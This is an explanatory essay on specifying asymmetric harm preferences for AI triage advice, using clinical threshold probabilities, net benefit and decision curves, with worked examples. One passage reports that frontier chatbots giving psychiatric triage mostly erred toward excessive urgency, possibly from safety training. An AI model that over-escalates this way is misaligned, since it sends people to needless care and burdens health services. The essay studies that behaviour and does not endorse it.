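# Specifying asymmetric harm preferences for AI decisions with clinical net-benefit methods

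## Two kinds of error and the probability at which to act

Anyone who decides without knowing all the facts can make two kinds of error, acting when there was no need or failing to act when there was. An asymmetric harm preference is a judgement about which error is worse and by how much. Doctors often make such judgements because they have to treat before they are sure. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A clinician may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, since the disease can kill and treatment has to come fast. The same clinician wants to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. The lowest probability at which a decision-maker would act is the threshold probability, written p_t, and it expresses the preference as a number. AI systems now give similar advice, so someone has to work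 out the right threshold for them too.

### Four outcomes of one piece of advice

An AI assistant might advise people at home with worrying symptoms on whether to go to the emergency department. For simplicity, assume it has only two answers, go or stay. The person either has an emergency or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person has an emergency | The person has no emergency |
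|---|---|---|
| **Assistant advises going** | True positive: urgent care arrives in time | False positive: an unnecessary trip |
| **Assistant advises staying** | False negative: a missed emergency | True negative: the person rightly stays home |

OpenAI launched one such assistant, ChatGPT Health, for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played the symptoms down. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department at once. When symptoms only called for monitoring at home, it never recommended the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the two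 risks asymmetric because a missed emergency can be fatal, while an unnecessary referral mostly wastes the health system's time and money.

The figure of 33 misses in 64 responses comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the same four vignettes in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The models missed 17% of the emergencies under the original exam-style prompt and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text. When they had to answer the same message with a single letter, they missed 21%. In every free-text "miss", the model recommended same-day care, which was one level short on the grading scale. The miss rate therefore depends partly on how researchers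 pose the question and score the reply.

Newer models still make both errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses and too urgent in 5.3%. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 7.3%.

### Measuring the errors

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the ChatGPT Health test as a yes-or-no decision, with 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. This section uses its numbers to introduce the standard terms.

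**Sensitivity** is the share of real emergencies that the assistant sends in. ChatGPT Health caught 31 of 64, or 48%. **Specificity** is the share of people without an emergency whom the assistant leaves at home. ChatGPT Health wrongly sent in about 10% of them, so its specificity was about 90%. **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are emergencies, which was 64 of 576, or 11%, in this test. The test's design determined that prevalence, and it will differ among the people who write to a real assistant.

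High sensitivity is easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* that always recommending the emergency department would miss none of the 25 emergencies among their 50 cases. It would also send in the other 25 people, who had no reason to go.

Suppose the assistant estimates the probability that the person has an emergency and advises going whenever it exceeds a cutoff somewhere between the extremes of "always go" and "never go". A lower cutoff catches more emergencies but causes more unnecessary trips. The pair of error rates at the cutoff in use is the system's **operating point**. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff gives the **receiver operating characteristic curve**, or ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that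 the system assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

A high AUC means that a model ranks patients well, but it does not tell clinicians where to set the cutoff. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), a review of 27 studies, cautions that good discrimination does not establish that a model does better at the thresholds clinicians would use. Ashour and El-Banna project that, under assumptions they specify, AI-assisted triage would mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness, which cannot be read from an ROC curve.

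**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 15 in 100 of the people to whom it gives a 15% chance of an emergency turn out to have one. A system can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every probability from a well-calibrated system were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the ROC curve, but a person whose real risk is 20% would be given 10%. Yamin and colleagues found that the language models they tested had AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99 on the main set of cases, but that most of them gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Calibration matters because a threshold of 15% is the right place to act only if people given a 15% chance of an emergency have one about 15% of the time.

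### Deriving the threshold

The clinical threshold comes from *Therapeutic Decision Making: A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. The idea of choosing by probability and utility goes back to Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi recount in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. Pauker and Kassirer made it usable for doctors by limiting it to one patient, one possible illness, one effective treatment and an uncertain diagnosis. Later writers extended the idea beyond treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the term "decision threshold" to include referral to a higher level of care, which is the decision the assistant faces.

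The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the person has an emergency. Give each of the four outcomes a utility U, a number for how good that outcome is, all things considered. The expected utility of each piece of advice is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(go) = p × U(go, emergency) + (1 − p) × U(go, no emergency)

EU(stay) = p × U(stay, emergency) + (1 − p) × U(stay, no emergency)

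At the threshold the two are equal. Set them equal, then put everything about people with an emergency on the left and everything about people without one on the right:

p × [U(go, emergency) − U(stay, emergency)] = (1 − p) × [U(stay, no emergency) − U(go, no emergency)]

The bracket on the left is the **benefit**: what a person with an emergency gains from going. The bracket on the right is the **harm**: what a person without an emergency loses by going. So p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm, and solving for p gives

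p_t = harm / (harm + benefit)

Going has the higher expected utility above this probability, and staying does below it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is benefit and H is harm, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives it as L/(L + P), where L is loss and P is profit.

In the formula, "harm" means only the loss from acting on someone without the condition, such as hours in a waiting room, a bill, or the use of a bed that someone else needed. A missed emergency, which in everyday speech would be the great harm, counts instead as a lost benefit, because the patient goes without the benefit of action. The loss from a false negative is therefore the benefit, the loss from a false positive is the harm, and the cost ratio is benefit divided by harm.

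An example from Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, shows why both quantities are differences. A patient may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, and the doctor can prescribe anticoagulants, which dissolve the danger of the clot but can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema's estimates of short-term mortality are:

| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| **Clot** | 2% | 10% |
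| **No clot** | 1% | 0% |

Treatment lowers the risk of death for a patient with a clot from 10% to 2%, so its benefit is 8 percentage points. Using the full 10% would overstate the benefit, because some patients with a clot die even with treatment. The harm is 1 percentage point, so treatment is warranted when the probability of a clot is above a threshold of 1/(1 + 8), or 11.1%. Similarly, the emergency department does not save everyone who arrives, so the benefit of going is only what earlier care adds.

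The four utilities affect p_t only through the ratio of two differences. Doubling all four therefore leaves p_t unchanged. So does subtracting the same amount from both outcomes in the emergency column to express how terrible emergencies are in general, because the assistant's advice cannot alter whether the person has one. This means nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life. Instead of setting four utilities, people only have to say how many unnecessary trips they would accept to prevent one missed emergency. That question is still uncomfortable, and it still weighs lives against inconvenience.

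### From cost ratio to threshold and back

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by harm gives p_t = 1/(1 + cost ratio), which makes conversion easy.

| Cost ratio: how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip | Calculation | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1 + 1) | 50% |
| 5 | 1/(1 + 5) | 16.7% |
| 9 | 1/(1 + 9) | 10% |

A threshold of one in ten means a ratio of nine, not ten, which is why the last row surprises some people. At a probability of 10%, nine people have no emergency for each person who has one, so the two harms balance when one missed emergency weighs as much as nine unnecessary trips. A ratio of ten gives a threshold of one in eleven.

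A threshold probability p_t implies a cost ratio of (1 − p_t)/p_t. The inverse of that ratio is the exchange weight, which is the weight given to a false positive in net benefit, a score for comparing ways of deciding. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, apply this conversion to individual patients. They think Pauker and Kassirer's method never spread far because it seemed to require a number for every outcome in advance. So they start from the patient's probability of disease and ask how much worse undertreating would have to be than overtreating to justify treatment. At 20%, failing to treat must be at least four times as bad as treating needlessly. In one of their cases, a healthy woman of 40 has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%. Antibiotics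 would make sense only if undertreating her were at least about 16 times as bad as overtreating her. Nixon and colleagues judge that undertreating is probably worse, but by far less than that, so they would wait.

A rough ratio is often enough to decide on treatment. Habbema gives the example of a doctor who knows only that the ratio for the clot patient is between 5 and 15. The threshold is then between about 6% and 17%, and if a patient's probability is outside that range, the decision doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

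*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of ordering a test first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the upper one, and in between test and act on the result. Habbema's clot patient could have venography, an X-ray of the veins, which settles the diagnosis but in his example kills 0.2% of patients. The test is worth its risk when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%. An AI assistant that can ask another question before giving advice is in a similar position, though asking takes only time. The single threshold applies when it has no more questions to ask.

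### Likelihood, values and the cutoff

Discussions of AI errors tend to conflate the probability of the condition, the harm of each error, and the system's cutoff. Suppose a caller has a 12% chance of an emergency. A clinic that considers a missed emergency 9 times as bad as an unnecessary visit wants this caller to come in, because its threshold is 10%. A clinic that considers it only 5 times as bad does not, because its threshold is 16.7%. The two clinics agree on every medical fact but weigh the errors differently. If the first clinic installs an assistant with a cutoff of 30%, the caller will stay home, even though the assistant estimates the risk correctly and the clinic wants the caller to come in.

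A system that cannot tell a heart attack from heartburn needs better medical knowledge, but one whose cutoff is in the wrong place needs only a different cutoff. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The fault seems to lie more in the cutoffs than in the chatbots' judgement, because they put the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers shifted those lines separately for each chatbot, accuracy rose with no loss in the detection of emergencies. They checked this only on reworded versions of the same cases, so it may not carry over to new patients. Using probabilities from the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, however,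 Yamin and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a change of cutoff alone could explain.

The right cutoff does not depend on how common emergencies are, provided the probabilities are well calibrated, but the error rates at that cutoff do. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the odds against the condition divided by the harm ratio. The ChatGPT Health test had eight non-emergencies for every emergency, so with a ratio of 5 the slope is 8/5, or 1.6. Lowering the cutoff is therefore worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 1.6 points of sensitivity. If only one caller in a hundred had an emergency, the required slope would be almost 20, and the same preference would lead to far fewer referrals. A hospital that copies another's sensitivity target may therefore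 be adopting a different trade-off without knowing it.

An assistant with no instructions about the trade-off still applies one. It tells some people to seek care and others to stay at home, and some cost ratios fit that division better than others. Cutoffs that look purely technical also imply a ratio. A developer who picks the cutoff with the fewest total errors has set it at 1. Another common choice is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that the ratio this implies changes with prevalence. By Rousson and Zumbrunn's slope rule, it is 9 where one person in ten has the condition and 1 where half do, regardless of anyone's preferences. With a language model, possibly nobody picked a cutoff. Yamin and colleagues write that a model's default behaviour "is not neutral", and they found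 that it differs between models. Weilnhammer and colleagues offer two guesses about why their chatbots lean towards urgency: the training text may be full of stories of people getting worse, or later safety training may have taught the models to be careful.

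## Net benefit and the decision curve

A threshold probability is enough to decide whether a single caller should come in. To choose between two triage systems, a hospital has to compare how many emergencies each one catches, how many it misses and how many people it sends in unnecessarily. **Net benefit** puts these results on one scale, using the hospital's threshold to set how much an unnecessary trip counts against an emergency caught.

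The usual presentation of net benefit comes from *Decision curve analysis* (2006) by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, though Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, credit the underlying quantity to an 1884 article by the philosopher Charles Peirce. Vickers and Elkin were unhappy with the existing tools for judging prediction models. Measures of accuracy don't account for what happens to the patient. A full decision analysis does, but it often needs extra data and is awkward to apply to a model that outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that needed only the data set on which researchers had tested the model, so they treated the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment as evidence of how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative.

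Vickers and Elkin tried the method on a decision in prostate cancer surgery. The cancer sometimes spreads into the seminal vesicles, two small glands next to the prostate. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains that a pathologist can confirm this only after the operation. The surgeon therefore has to use a predicted probability to decide beforehand whether to remove the vesicles. Removing healthy vesicles can make the patient incontinent, while leaving invaded ones in place risks a return of the cancer. Vickers and Elkin calculated the net benefit of several models for predicting invasion and plotted it against the threshold probability. The plot showed the thresholds at which a model was worth using, how much it gained there, and which model was best.

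### The formula

Start from a policy of acting on no one. Compared with that, a system makes a difference only to the people it flags. Each true positive gains the benefit of action and each false positive suffers the harm, so the system as a whole is worth

TP × benefit − FP × harm

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Kerr and colleagues get from here to net benefit in two steps. Dividing by the benefit makes one true positive the unit, so that each false positive costs harm/benefit. The threshold formula, p_t = harm/(harm + benefit), then allows them to replace harm/benefit with p_t/(1 − p_t), which is the exchange weight. For a group of N people, the result per person is

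net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Net benefit divides the counts of true and false positives by the total number of people in the group, with or without the condition, so it depends on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The formula has no separate term for false negatives because it measures benefit relative to acting on no one, a policy that scores zero. A person whose emergency the system misses is no worse off than under that policy, but the miss still lowers the system's score because it means one fewer true positive.

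The system flags everyone whose probability is at least the threshold p_t, and the same threshold determines the exchange weight. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests*, argue that consistency requires using the same number for both. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer should biopsy when the risk is at least 10%, and should count the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. They compare the calculation to finding the profit of a wine importer who earns dollars and spends euros, and who needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other.

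### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to the emergency assistant and 100 of them have an emergency. The table shows what happens at three thresholds.

| Threshold probability | Emergencies sent in | Unnecessary trips | Exchange weight | Net benefit of the assistant | Net benefit of sending everyone | Net benefit of sending no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 300 | 1/19 | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0 |
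| 10% | 80 | 180 | 1/9 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 1/4 | 0.040 | −0.125 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the assistant's net benefit is 80/1,000 − 180/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.080 − 0.020 = 0.060. This means the assistant is as useful as one that sent in 60 people per 1,000, all with emergencies. A perfect assistant would score 0.100, the prevalence, because it would send in all 100 emergencies and nobody else. Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by this maximum. The result, 60% here, is easier to judge as large or small.

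The last two columns are the **default strategies**, acting on everyone and acting on no one. They need no prediction, so a system that cannot beat both is not worth using at a given threshold. Sending in everyone catches all 100 emergencies but causes 900 unnecessary trips. At a threshold of 10%, the harm of those trips equals the benefit of catching the emergencies, so the net benefit is zero, the same as for sending in no one. Kerr and colleagues show that the two defaults always tie when the threshold equals the prevalence. Someone who knows only that 10% of callers have an emergency, and who would act at a 10% risk, has no reason to favour either.

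One of the defaults is often what doctors already do. Urologists routinely biopsy men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, so *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) treats "biopsy everyone" as the policy that any new test for these men must outperform. For an assistant that people consult at home, neither default quite describes what happens without it, because people who get no advice decide for themselves. A fair evaluation would include their own decisions as another option.

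A **decision curve** plots the table as a graph, with threshold probability on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. The line for sending no one is flat at zero. The line for sending everyone starts at 0.100 at a threshold of zero, where unnecessary trips carry no penalty, and falls more and more steeply. It passes through 0.053 at a threshold of 5%, crosses zero at 10% and reaches −0.125 at 20%. The assistant's line starts at the same point, because at a threshold of zero it also sends everyone, but it falls more gently and is above both defaults at all three thresholds. A reader finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and picks the policy whose line is highest there.

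The lines for two policies often cross, and then the best policy depends on the reader's values. Vickers and colleagues (2016) imagine a study of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have a high-grade cancer. Biopsying them all finds 25 cancers but means 75 unnecessary biopsies. Using a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy finds 22 cancers, with 50 unnecessary biopsies. Using the marker therefore means three more missed cancers and 25 fewer unnecessary biopsies, so it is better only if a missed cancer is less than 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of about 11%, which is where the two lines cross. Urologists with a threshold of 10% should biopsy everyone, but the difference is small, with a net benefit of 0.167 against 0.164 for the marker.

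### Counting unnecessary actions avoided

Where the current practice is to act on everyone, people may find it more natural to ask how many unnecessary actions a system would prevent. This number is the difference in net benefit between the system and acting on everyone, divided by the exchange weight. For the assistant at a threshold of 10%, it is (0.060 − 0) / (1/9) = 0.54 per person, or 540 fewer unnecessary trips per 1,000 people.

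Counting directly gives the same answer. Compared with sending in everyone, the assistant prevents 720 of the 900 unnecessary trips but misses 20 emergencies. Each missed emergency counts as nine unnecessary trips, so the 20 misses offset 180 of the trips prevented, leaving 540. Rousson and Zumbrunn call this the net benefit for the untreated, as distinct from the usual net benefit for the treated.

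The figure of 540 is easy to misread as the drop in trips that would appear in the hospital's records. The actual changes would be 720 fewer unnecessary trips and 20 people with emergencies left at home. Anyone who quotes the 540 to the public should quote those two numbers with it.

### Accuracy, F-scores and AUC

Judging the assistant by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, gives very different results. Its accuracy is 69% at a cutoff of 5%, 80% at 10% and 88% at 20%. Sending no one has the highest accuracy, 90%, but misses every emergency. Accuracy favours this policy because maximising it sets the cost ratio at 1, which treats missing an emergency as no worse than sending someone unnecessarily.

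Machine-learning researchers often report the F1 score instead. It is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of people flagged plus the number who have the condition. The assistant's F1 is 0.37 at a cutoff of 5%, 0.44 at 10% and 0.50 at 20%, so a developer tuning it for F1 would pick 20% without asking anyone how bad a missed emergency is. Flagging an extra group of people raises F1 only if the share of them with the condition is more than half the current score. The implied threshold is therefore half the system's F1, and it rises as the system improves. A variant called F-beta gives sensitivity extra weight through a number β, and its implied threshold is the score divided by 1 + β². Because both thresholds depend on how good the system is, neither score is a way to state a preference.

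The AUC has a different limitation. Joining up the assistant's operating points gives an AUC of about 0.85 for every user, however they weigh the errors. In *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe how Nam and colleagues compared two models for predicting prostate cancer, PCPT and Sunnybrook, in men with raised PSA. Sunnybrook had the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A clinician cannot tell from these results whether Sunnybrook's better ranking makes up for its worse calibration, or whether 0.61 is good enough. The decision curve showed that neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man with raised PSA unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would want a 30% risk of cancer before they agreed to a biopsy, so for most patients,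 choosing Sunnybrook for its AUC would have been no better than using no model.

Net benefit, unlike the AUC, falls when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a fault halved every probability the assistant produced. At a threshold of 10%, it would then send in only the people whose real risk was at least 20%. Per 1,000 people, that would be 60 emergencies and 80 unnecessary trips. With the exchange weight still at 1/9, net benefit would drop from 0.060 to 0.051, equivalent to catching nine fewer emergencies. According to Kerr and colleagues, miscalibration can only lower net benefit. It can even make a model worse than no model. In the biopsy example by Vickers and colleagues (2016), a slightly miscalibrated statistical model does worse at very low thresholds than biopsying everyone, despite an AUC of 0.822.

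### Cost curves

Computer scientists have a plot of their own for this purpose, the cost curve, which shows expected loss, so lower is better. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare it with the decision curve and find that one type, the Brier curve, holds the same information in another form. Brier loss at a threshold t adds the false negatives per person, weighted by 1 − t, to the false positives per person, weighted by t, and doubles the sum. Its relation to net benefit is

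net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t))

For the assistant at 10%, Brier loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.020 + 0.1 × 0.180), or 0.072, so net benefit is 0.100 − 0.072/1.8, or 0.060, as before. At any single threshold, the system with the highest net benefit therefore also has the lowest Brier loss, and an analyst can use either plot to compare systems.

Decision curves and Brier curves differ when someone compares heights at different thresholds, because they scale harms differently. A decision curve keeps the harm of a missed case at 1 and lets the harm of a false positive grow with the threshold. A Brier curve keeps the sum of the two harms at 2. Millard and colleagues argue that real harms may follow neither pattern. An older man, for example, has fewer years to gain from an early cancer diagnosis and a higher risk of complications from a biopsy, so both harms change with age and their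 sum may not stay fixed. Averaging either curve over thresholds therefore requires an extra judgement about harms.

Millard and colleagues also borrow an idea from cost curves and add a line to the decision curve showing the net benefit the model would have if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. A wide gap between that line and the model's own means that its developers could increase net benefit a lot by correcting the probabilities, without building a new model.

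### Why the curve cannot supply the threshold

The assistant's net benefit is 0.074 at a threshold of 5% and 0.040 at 20%, but these figures do not show that 5% is the better cutoff, because the exchange weight changes along with the cutoff. An unnecessary trip counts as a loss of one nineteenth of an emergency caught at 5%, and a quarter of one at 20%. This change is easier to see when the cutoff and the preference are specified separately.

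| What the hospital wants | Net benefit with a 5% cutoff | Net benefit with a 10% cutoff | Net benefit with a 20% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% (weight 1/19) | **0.074** | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Threshold of 10% (weight 1/9) | 0.057 | **0.060** | 0.051 |
| Threshold of 20% (weight 1/4) | 0.015 | 0.035 | **0.040** |

The bold figures form the decision curve. A hospital can move along its own row by changing the cutoff, and the best cutoff in each row is the one that matches the hospital's threshold. It can move to a higher row only by changing its judgment of how bad an unnecessary trip is. If a hospital with a 10% threshold adopted the 5% cutoff because the curve is higher there, its net benefit would fall from 0.060 to 0.057, not rise to 0.074.

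Kerr and colleagues argue more generally that the data used to draw a decision curve can't determine the right threshold. Those data are predicted risks and a record of who turned out to have the condition. They don't include how much the treatment helps people who need it or harms people who don't. Since decision curves usually slope downwards, choosing the highest point also pushes the threshold towards zero, where the system acts on everyone regardless of its predictions.

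Some researchers instead choose the threshold where the model's line is furthest above the defaults. For a well-calibrated model, the gap over the better default is always widest where the threshold equals the prevalence, because the defaults do worst there. This method therefore sets the threshold by how common the condition is. In a biopsy example from *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*, the model does worse than biopsying everyone at the threshold doctors normally use, around 10%, but a reader might conclude from the graph that the model should be used with thresholds of 25% to 50%.

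Published studies still make these mistakes. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025), on an eye disease caused by diabetes, defined the "reasonable" range of thresholds as the interval between the points where the model's line meets the two default lines. By that rule, any model that beats the defaults anywhere is useful across its whole reasonable range, so the check is circular. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) reports a maximum net benefit between 25% and 30% and refers to "optimized" thresholds. It warns that these thresholds will not transfer to real emergency departments, where 5% to 15% of patients have sepsis, compared with a third in its data. But a realistic prevalence would not have justified the thresholds either, because they were not based on a judgment of how many needless treatments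 are worth accepting to avoid one missed case of sepsis.

It is best to choose a range of thresholds before looking at the results. Vickers and colleagues (2016) show how a urologist might justify a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsy. About 5% of 70-year-old men have a high-grade cancer, and nobody proposes to biopsy nearly all of them. Biopsies also cause infections in around 4% of patients, and the risk of cancer ought to be higher than that. The urologist can imagine a patient who dislikes medical procedures refusing a biopsy unless the risk reached 15%, but hardly anyone refusing at 20%. The range only has to exclude implausible thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but interprets only those from 5% to 30%, a range fixed in advance. It states that a missed cancer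 counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and 2.33 times as much at 30%.

Close to 2,000 papers a year now mention decision curve analysis in their abstracts, so it matters how common the bad practice is. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors...*, listed six errors and searched systematically for published examples. Interpretation was correct in 92% of the studies, but only 81% clearly reported the clinical decision at issue. A range of thresholds makes sense only for a particular decision, so nearly a fifth of the studies did not give readers what they needed to judge the range.

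### The dispute over confidence intervals

Net benefit calculated from a sample is uncertain, and several groups of statisticians have proposed confidence intervals and significance tests for it. Vickers helped start this practice with *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), which included a method for calculating the intervals. By 2023, he and his co-authors thought the practice was generally harmful.

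Their 2023 review of the proposals found little explanation of how readers should use an interval. Sande and colleagues, for example, wrote that testing allows researchers to compare models "more rigorously", without saying what that meant. Others gave better reasons. Marsh and colleagues wanted intervals to show whether a biomarker deserves more research, has no promise or needs more data. In an editorial, Kerr and colleagues argued that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, and that it matters most where the current policy is to treat no one.

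Vickers and colleagues reply that a decision differs from a scientific hypothesis because it cannot be postponed. They imagine a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus has arrived on time in 70% of past trips and the other in 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, since the only alternative is to toss a coin. Similarly, a doctor who sees a patient the day after a study comes out has to decide whether to biopsy, and should follow the policy with the highest expected net benefit.

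They also work out what requiring statistical significance would mean in practice. Their example is a well-calibrated model for high-grade prostate cancer with an AUC of 0.76, tested on 600 men, a quarter of whom have the disease. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, against 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men, yet its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Reliably excluding zero would take a study four or five times as large at that threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 men would probably not be enough. Comparing two models could take millions. Requiring a significant advantage before anyone may use a model would keep many helpful models out of clinics.

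The argument is convincing for a doctor with a patient in the room. It is weaker for a hospital deciding whether to install a system, because the hospital can keep its present practice for another year while it collects data, and switching has costs that net benefit leaves out. Vickers and colleagues (2019) accept the point about costs and suggest asking how many people one would test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the inverse of that number from net benefit. In the 2016 paper they apply this to a model that needs an MRI scan. A doctor who would order at most 30 scans to find one cancer should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, which is more than half of the emergency assistant's gain at a threshold of 10%.

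They still use uncertainty to guide research. If the interval includes a real possibility of harm, they would use the model now and collect more data. They recommend deciding how much data to collect with value of information analysis, which compares the expected improvement in future decisions with the cost of the research. This analysis also suits the hospital better than a significance test because it counts what patients lose while the hospital waits.

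## What a single cost ratio assumes

Net benefit reduces a hospital's view of missed emergencies and unnecessary trips to one number, the cost ratio. That number can express the whole preference only if five premises hold:

1. All errors of one kind are equally bad.
2. Errors add up in the same way, whoever bears them.
3. There are only two actions, such as going to the emergency department and staying at home.
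4. The people who state the preference want to maximise expected utility.
5. They are willing to trade the two harms against each other at some rate.

None of these is strictly true. Some failures hardly affect the decision, and others need a repair to the method.

### Premise 1: errors of one kind are equally bad

Net benefit counts all false negatives equally. If an assistant's task is to find everyone who needs care, missing a heart attack, which may be fatal, counts the same as missing a sprained ankle, which causes a temporary limp. In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) state the underlying assumption that every true positive has the same expected benefit and every false positive the same expected cost, whatever the predicted risk.

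Diagnostic errors vary widely in how much harm they do. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports on 52 hospital patients with a diagnostic error. Nine came to no harm, eight to minor harm, 30 to moderate harm and five to major harm. The right threshold can also vary widely within one disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of how clinicians in South Africa would treat people with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. The treatment threshold was about 80% for a stable hospital patient, 3.4% for an unstable one, and close to zero for an unstable patient who might have meningitis.

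The premise is less strict than it looks, however, because it concerns expected harm. Missed cases can differ in severity as long as the mix of severities is much the same at every predicted risk, since the average harm then gives the right threshold. If the mix changes with the risk, a single threshold can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose that missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, and missing a broken wrist is only as bad as an unnecessary trip, so their thresholds are 1% and 50%. If one emergency in twelve is a heart attack and the rest are broken wrists, the average ratio is about 9 and the shared threshold about 10%. A caller with a 4% chance of a heart attack then stays at home and one with a 30% chance of a broken wrist comes in, although the hospital's own values call for the opposite in each case.

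One repair is to give each level of severity its own threshold. Quintana and colleagues compare models that sort patients with acute diarrhoea in Bangladesh into severe, some or no dehydration. Severe dehydration requires admission and intravenous fluids, so they consider thresholds of 5% to 15%, at which a missed case is 5.7 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. For dehydration of any degree they use 60% to 80%, at which unnecessary treatment is the worse error. They calculate net benefit for each question as a share of its maximum, then combine the two with an importance weight w:

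overall score = w × score for severe dehydration + (1 − w) × score for any dehydration

The main analysis gives severe dehydration about twice the weight of any dehydration. The model for children under five reached 38% to 52% of the maximum, depending on the thresholds assumed for clinicians, and it beat the World Health Organization's algorithm at every importance weight.

The weights need care because they apply to whole categories, not single patients. Dividing by the maximum, which is the prevalence, makes a rare category count as much as a common one before weighting. If severe dehydration were a fifth as common as dehydration of any degree, giving it twice the weight would make finding one severe case count ten times as much as finding one case of any degree.

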